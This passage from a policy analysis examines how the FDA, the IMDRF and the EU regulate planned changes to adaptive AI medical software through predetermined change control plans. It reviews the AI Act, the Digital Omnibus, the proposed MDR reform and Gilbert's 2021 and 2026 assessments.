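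The extra work and possible delay may put some companies off. A company has to design and defend tests for future models while still seeking approval for its first, and a more complicated submission can delay the launch. A company with a device already on sale has to file a new submission to add a plan. In the FDA's webinar, an industry participant asked why the agency's list of ways to get a first plan omitted the Special 510(k), a route for certain changes to a company's own device. Paulsen answered that using that route might be difficult given the amount of information reviewers need.

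A plan is optional, and it is worthwhile only if the company can predict what it will want to change. A company that expects one major redesign in three years may find an ordinary submission cheaper.

### Plans for all medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in 2026. It applies to all medical device software, whether or not it uses AI. Gilbert and his colleagues had discussed a similar British proposal in 2023. The US statute already allowed plans for software without AI, and in August 2024 the FDA had issued draft guidance on plans for devices of any type. The IMDRF document's short reference list does not include Gilbert's work.

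The IMDRF plan has the same three parts under slightly different names: a Description of Changes, a Change Plan and an Impact Assessment. Changes must again stay within the original intended use. The forum recommends acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and "clinically meaningful". A margin like Fibresolve's, derived from the width of a confidence interval, would need a further argument to show that it is clinically meaningful. The forum also recommends continuing to monitor the cumulative effect of changes and confirming that the evidence still supports the device's use.

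The IMDRF acknowledges that plans make submissions harder to write and review, and that some regulators must meet the same legal deadlines whether or not a submission includes one. It suggests that a company could avoid delaying a launch by leaving the plan out of its first submission and adding it to its first request to change the product.

The document is not binding and doesn't list acceptable changes. Regulators differ on which software changes need approval, and some may not allow versions adapted to a single hospital or patient. Others may not accept change plans, so a company could have permission to update its software in one country but have to wait for a full review in another.

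## What Gilbert asked of the EU and what the EU has done

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed its own version of advance approval, but only in outline. It was part of the proposed AI Act, a law for AI in every industry. High-risk systems, including AI in medical devices, would need a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". The draft exempted changes "pre-determined by the provider", meaning the manufacturer, if the original assessment had covered them.

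Gilbert and his coauthors called this the critical clause, because it implied an algorithm change protocol without naming one or specifying its contents. The maker of the tumor detector could tell its notified body that it planned to retrain twice a year, but neither would know what limits and tests the plan needed.

They expected "a clear legal requirement" for change protocols, with no detail on how to meet it. The clause reads more like a permission, since a maker without a protocol could still ask for a new assessment after each change. The difference hardly matters for a detector that adjusts itself after every biopsy, because nobody could reassess it that often.

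The paper attributes the vagueness partly to how the EU consulted. The FDA had asked for comments on a specific design for medical software, while the Commission asked for comments on a white paper about high-risk AI of all kinds. Gilbert and his coauthors reviewed the responses and found little focused discussion of how to oversee medical software that learns.

### What the 2021 paper asked for

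Gilbert and his coauthors wanted a detailed action plan and a public consultation like the FDA's. They also suggested a quicker route through guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators chaired by the Commission. The guidance would cover change protocols and monitoring in ordinary use. They wanted patients to help design the rules, along with specialists in monitoring, clinical evaluation, labeling and real-time learning.

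Technical standards could also require change protocols. In 2020 COCIR, a European trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, concluded that makers could already sell learning software under the MDR. It still recommended practical guidance and a change to IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, that would require makers of adaptive products to define a change protocol. The draft of the standard's next edition included this requirement.

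Gilbert and his coauthors supported the change but doubted it would be enough. Standards take a long time to revise, and the people revising this one were mostly experts in software development. A notified body would still have to judge whether a particular protocol was good enough, and the new text might not help. Their case is somewhat less urgent because even COCIR, the industry's own association, thought the existing law workable.

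They also thought the EU could not simply copy the FDA, and that data protection, monitoring, and public attitudes to AI needed European solutions. The paper covers these in a few lines and proposes no solutions. Data protection is the most concrete of the three, because the tumor detector's maker can't retrain on new X-rays unless hospitals can legally share them. The paper describes the EU's monitoring system as less established than the American one, and gives no figures on public attitudes.

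### What is law and what is only proposed

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it does for planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Enacted in 2024, but high-risk requirements for devices start in August 2028 | Exempts them from a new assessment under the AI Act |
| Joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6/AIB 2025-1 | Published in 2025, not binding | Explains how to combine AI Act and MDR checks |
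| Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 | Enacted in July 2026 | Delays the high-risk requirements and lets the Commission limit duplicate ones |
| Reform of the MDR | Proposed in December 2025 | Would let makers and notified bodies agree on PCCPs |

Article 43(4) of the AI Act keeps the exception from the 2021 draft. It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, provided the maker has decided on the changes by the time of the initial assessment. The technical documentation must describe those changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant. The Act doesn't specify how much performance may fall or which earlier version a new model has to match.

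Article 43(4) also leaves the MDR's rule on significant changes in place, so a maker whose plan satisfies the AI Act could still have to wait for its notified body to review an update under the MDR.

The MDCG and the EU's AI Board jointly published guidance in 2025. According to Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, it describes how to fit the AI Act's requirements into a device's conformity assessment, but makers must still meet both sets of rules. Gilbert and his four co-authors on that article still ask the Commission and the MDCG for "proper guidance" on PCCPs, so in their view the 2025 document had not met his 2021 request.

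The Digital Omnibus delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements to August 2028. It also lets the Commission limit those requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, and until it does, device makers won't know which AI Act duties they must meet.

The Commission proposed a bigger change in December 2025. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the obligations in Chapter III no longer apply to them directly. Devices would also lose the exemption in Article 43(4), which is in the same chapter, leaving only a plan under the MDR. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose the narrower change in the Omnibus, but Freyer and colleagues note that they could still move devices as part of the MDR reform.

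### The change plan in the MDR reform

The reform's provision on PCCPs is a single sentence in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025), and it covers devices of every kind. "Where appropriate", the notified body and the manufacturer "shall agree" on a plan that allows the manufacturer "to implement changes in accordance with such a plan without prior information", meaning without telling the notified body first. The sentence is in Annex VII, which sets requirements for notified bodies, although the table in Freyer and colleagues' article places it in Annex IX.

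Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, told a conference that the Commission had taken inspiration from the AI Act when it added PCCPs (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

Gilbert's 2021 complaint applies almost unchanged to this sentence. The proposed text would give the EU a name for the plan, but it has no counterpart to the FDA's advice on what a plan should contain. It is more flexible than the AI Act in one respect, because it doesn't tie the plan to the initial assessment. A maker might be able to agree on a plan later or revise one, though this is unclear from the text.

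The proposal would strengthen some parts of monitoring and weaken others. Makers would have to send their notified body a summary of changes and data from post-market surveillance at set intervals. The FDA doesn't routinely get this much, so in this respect the EU could come closer to having the "sufficiently involved" regulator that Gilbert's safety argument requires.

But notified bodies could audit a company every two years instead of every year if earlier audits and safety data raised no concerns. The tumor detector's maker could release four new models between audits. Makers would also update their safety reports less often and have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that did not involve death, a serious deterioration in health or a threat to public health.

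Some software might need no plan, because the reform would put medical software in the lowest risk class by default, where makers don't need a notified body. But Freyer and colleagues expect the exceptions to this default to cover nearly everything. They are more worried about software that hospitals make for their own use, which is exempt from conformity assessment. The reform would let hospitals share such software and keep using it for ten years after an equivalent commercial product appears. A company could then reach patients without a conformity assessment of its own by supplying software under a hospital's responsibility.

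The reform is not yet law. The Parliament's public health committee has approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the Parliament would vote in December. The Parliament and the Council must still agree on the same text. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports the reform's clearer rules on product changes.

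According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commission expected the law to be adopted by mid-2027. Freyer and colleagues think 2027 or 2028 is likely. Most of the changes would apply six months after the law enters into force, so even on the Commission's timetable, makers could not use the new provision until about the end of 2027, five years after Congress gave the FDA its powers. Baker McKenzie warns of further delay while notified bodies rewrite their procedures and contracts.

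### Did vague rules do the damage he predicted?

In 2021, Gilbert and his coauthors predicted that unclear rules would make oversight uneven, delay patients' access to new technology and hurt European AI companies.

The prediction about oversight has the best support. Before proposing the reform, the European Commission evaluated the MDR and the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that national authorities and notified bodies do not apply the requirements consistently enough. This finding concerns devices in general. Gilbert and his coauthors were also already describing the system as fragmented in 2021, so they were partly predicting something that had already happened.

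A one-sentence rule on PCCPs is still worrying because the EU has 51 notified bodies for medical devices, and each would need its own procedure for agreeing on plans. One might require each new version of a tumor detector to match the original, while another might accept a comparison with the last release, which would leave room for bio-creep.

The evidence on access is less direct. The evaluation found that fewer innovative and niche devices were available, and Freyer and colleagues cite reports of manufacturers delaying or canceling launches. Both sources give the cost and complexity of the MDR as a whole as the cause. Freyer and colleagues also write that the burden of reassessment often leads makers to sell static models. That claim is much closer to the prediction, but they give no data for it.

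Reassessment can slow an update. In December 2025 the Commission published draft rules that would limit a notified body's review of a planned substantial change to 135 days, according to Baker McKenzie. For a detector that gets a new model every six months, a review of that length would take up about three-quarters of the time between releases.

The FDA had not authorized any adaptive devices by late 2024, despite its detailed draft guidance, so vague European rules can't be the whole explanation for the lack of them. Companies may find these products hard to test or insure, or may not see enough demand for them.

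The evaluation found that the MDR had made European companies, especially small ones, less competitive, but rules on updates are only one of many costs. The European Commission made no impact assessment for the reform. It estimated savings of more than €3 billion a year, but that figure covers a large package of measures, so we can't tell from it how much PCCPs would save. Companies and business associations sent about 61% of the 427 valid responses to the Commission's call for evidence, and consumer organizations sent one response.

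Gilbert and his coauthors added that uneven oversight was unlikely to keep patients safe. The evaluation found that the regulations had made devices safer overall, but it didn't test this claim for AI updates.

### Gilbert's assessment in 2026

Freyer and colleagues published their assessment of the reform on November 18, 2026, with Gilbert as last author. It is a comment article based on the authors' expertise and presents no new data. The second author, Koen Cobbaert, works at Philips, which would benefit from easier updates because it sells medical equipment that uses AI.

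They call PCCPs "a positive development" but only a partial solution. A plan covers changes that the maker can foresee when applying, and they say that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. They add, without giving examples, that manufacturers in the US and elsewhere have found that the freedom a plan gives depends on what the regulator will accept.

They conclude that PCCPs don't suit the "open-ended adaptation" of many advanced systems. Their examples are continuously learning diagnostic models and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and may consult outside sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers.

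In 2021 Gilbert presented change plans as the answer to the major problem of models that learn in or near real time. Five years later, he and his coauthors say these plans leave that problem largely unsolved. AI agents partly explain the shift, since the 2021 paper was about models with a defined medical task.

The criticism applies more to agents than to continuous learning. A detector that adjusts itself after every biopsy still performs one task, and its maker doesn't have to predict each adjustment. A plan could set a minimum sensitivity and require the software to return to an earlier version if its sensitivity fell below that level. This is the kind of boundary on clinical behavior described in the 2021 paper, and the FDA's guidance allows it in principle. The main difficulty is measuring performance quickly enough to know when the software should revert.

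The boundary would be harder to define for an agent. Its answer to a doctor's question might change because someone added a paper to PubMed, even though the maker changed nothing. If the agent can also take on tasks that nobody tested, a minimum score on the original task is little evidence that it is safe.

There is a good argument that regulators should not approve such open-ended changes in advance. A regulator can approve a future change if it knows what will change and what test the result must pass. Without that information, it is approving the manufacturer's judgment instead. PCCPs exclude open-ended change by design, and the IMDRF holds that a change plan should be "focused and bounded". The 2021 paper also supports this argument, since its safety case relied on normal review for anything outside the agreed limits.

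Freyer and colleagues point out that static models drift, so refusing updates can also hurt patients. That is a strong argument for faster reviews and better monitoring, but it doesn't show how a regulator could safely approve a change that nobody has described. They don't propose a way to do this, and their table of recommendations has a dash in the row for open-ended adaptation.

The reform would also create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators test new products and rules together under supervision. Freyer and colleagues think these could be useful for adaptive algorithms, but sandboxes are temporary and limited to single projects, so they can't replace ordinary approval.

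Their recommendations are more modest than their criticism. They want the Commission and the MDCG to explain how to implement PCCPs, and to define the evidence, monitoring and triggers for reassessment that apply when software changes outside an agreed plan. For agents, they want the same bodies to clarify who is responsible and what a conformity assessment covers. They also want EUDAMED, the EU's device database, to link each product's certificates and clinical evidence to its software versions and later changes. A hospital could then look up which version of the tumor detector it was using and what had changed since the original assessment.
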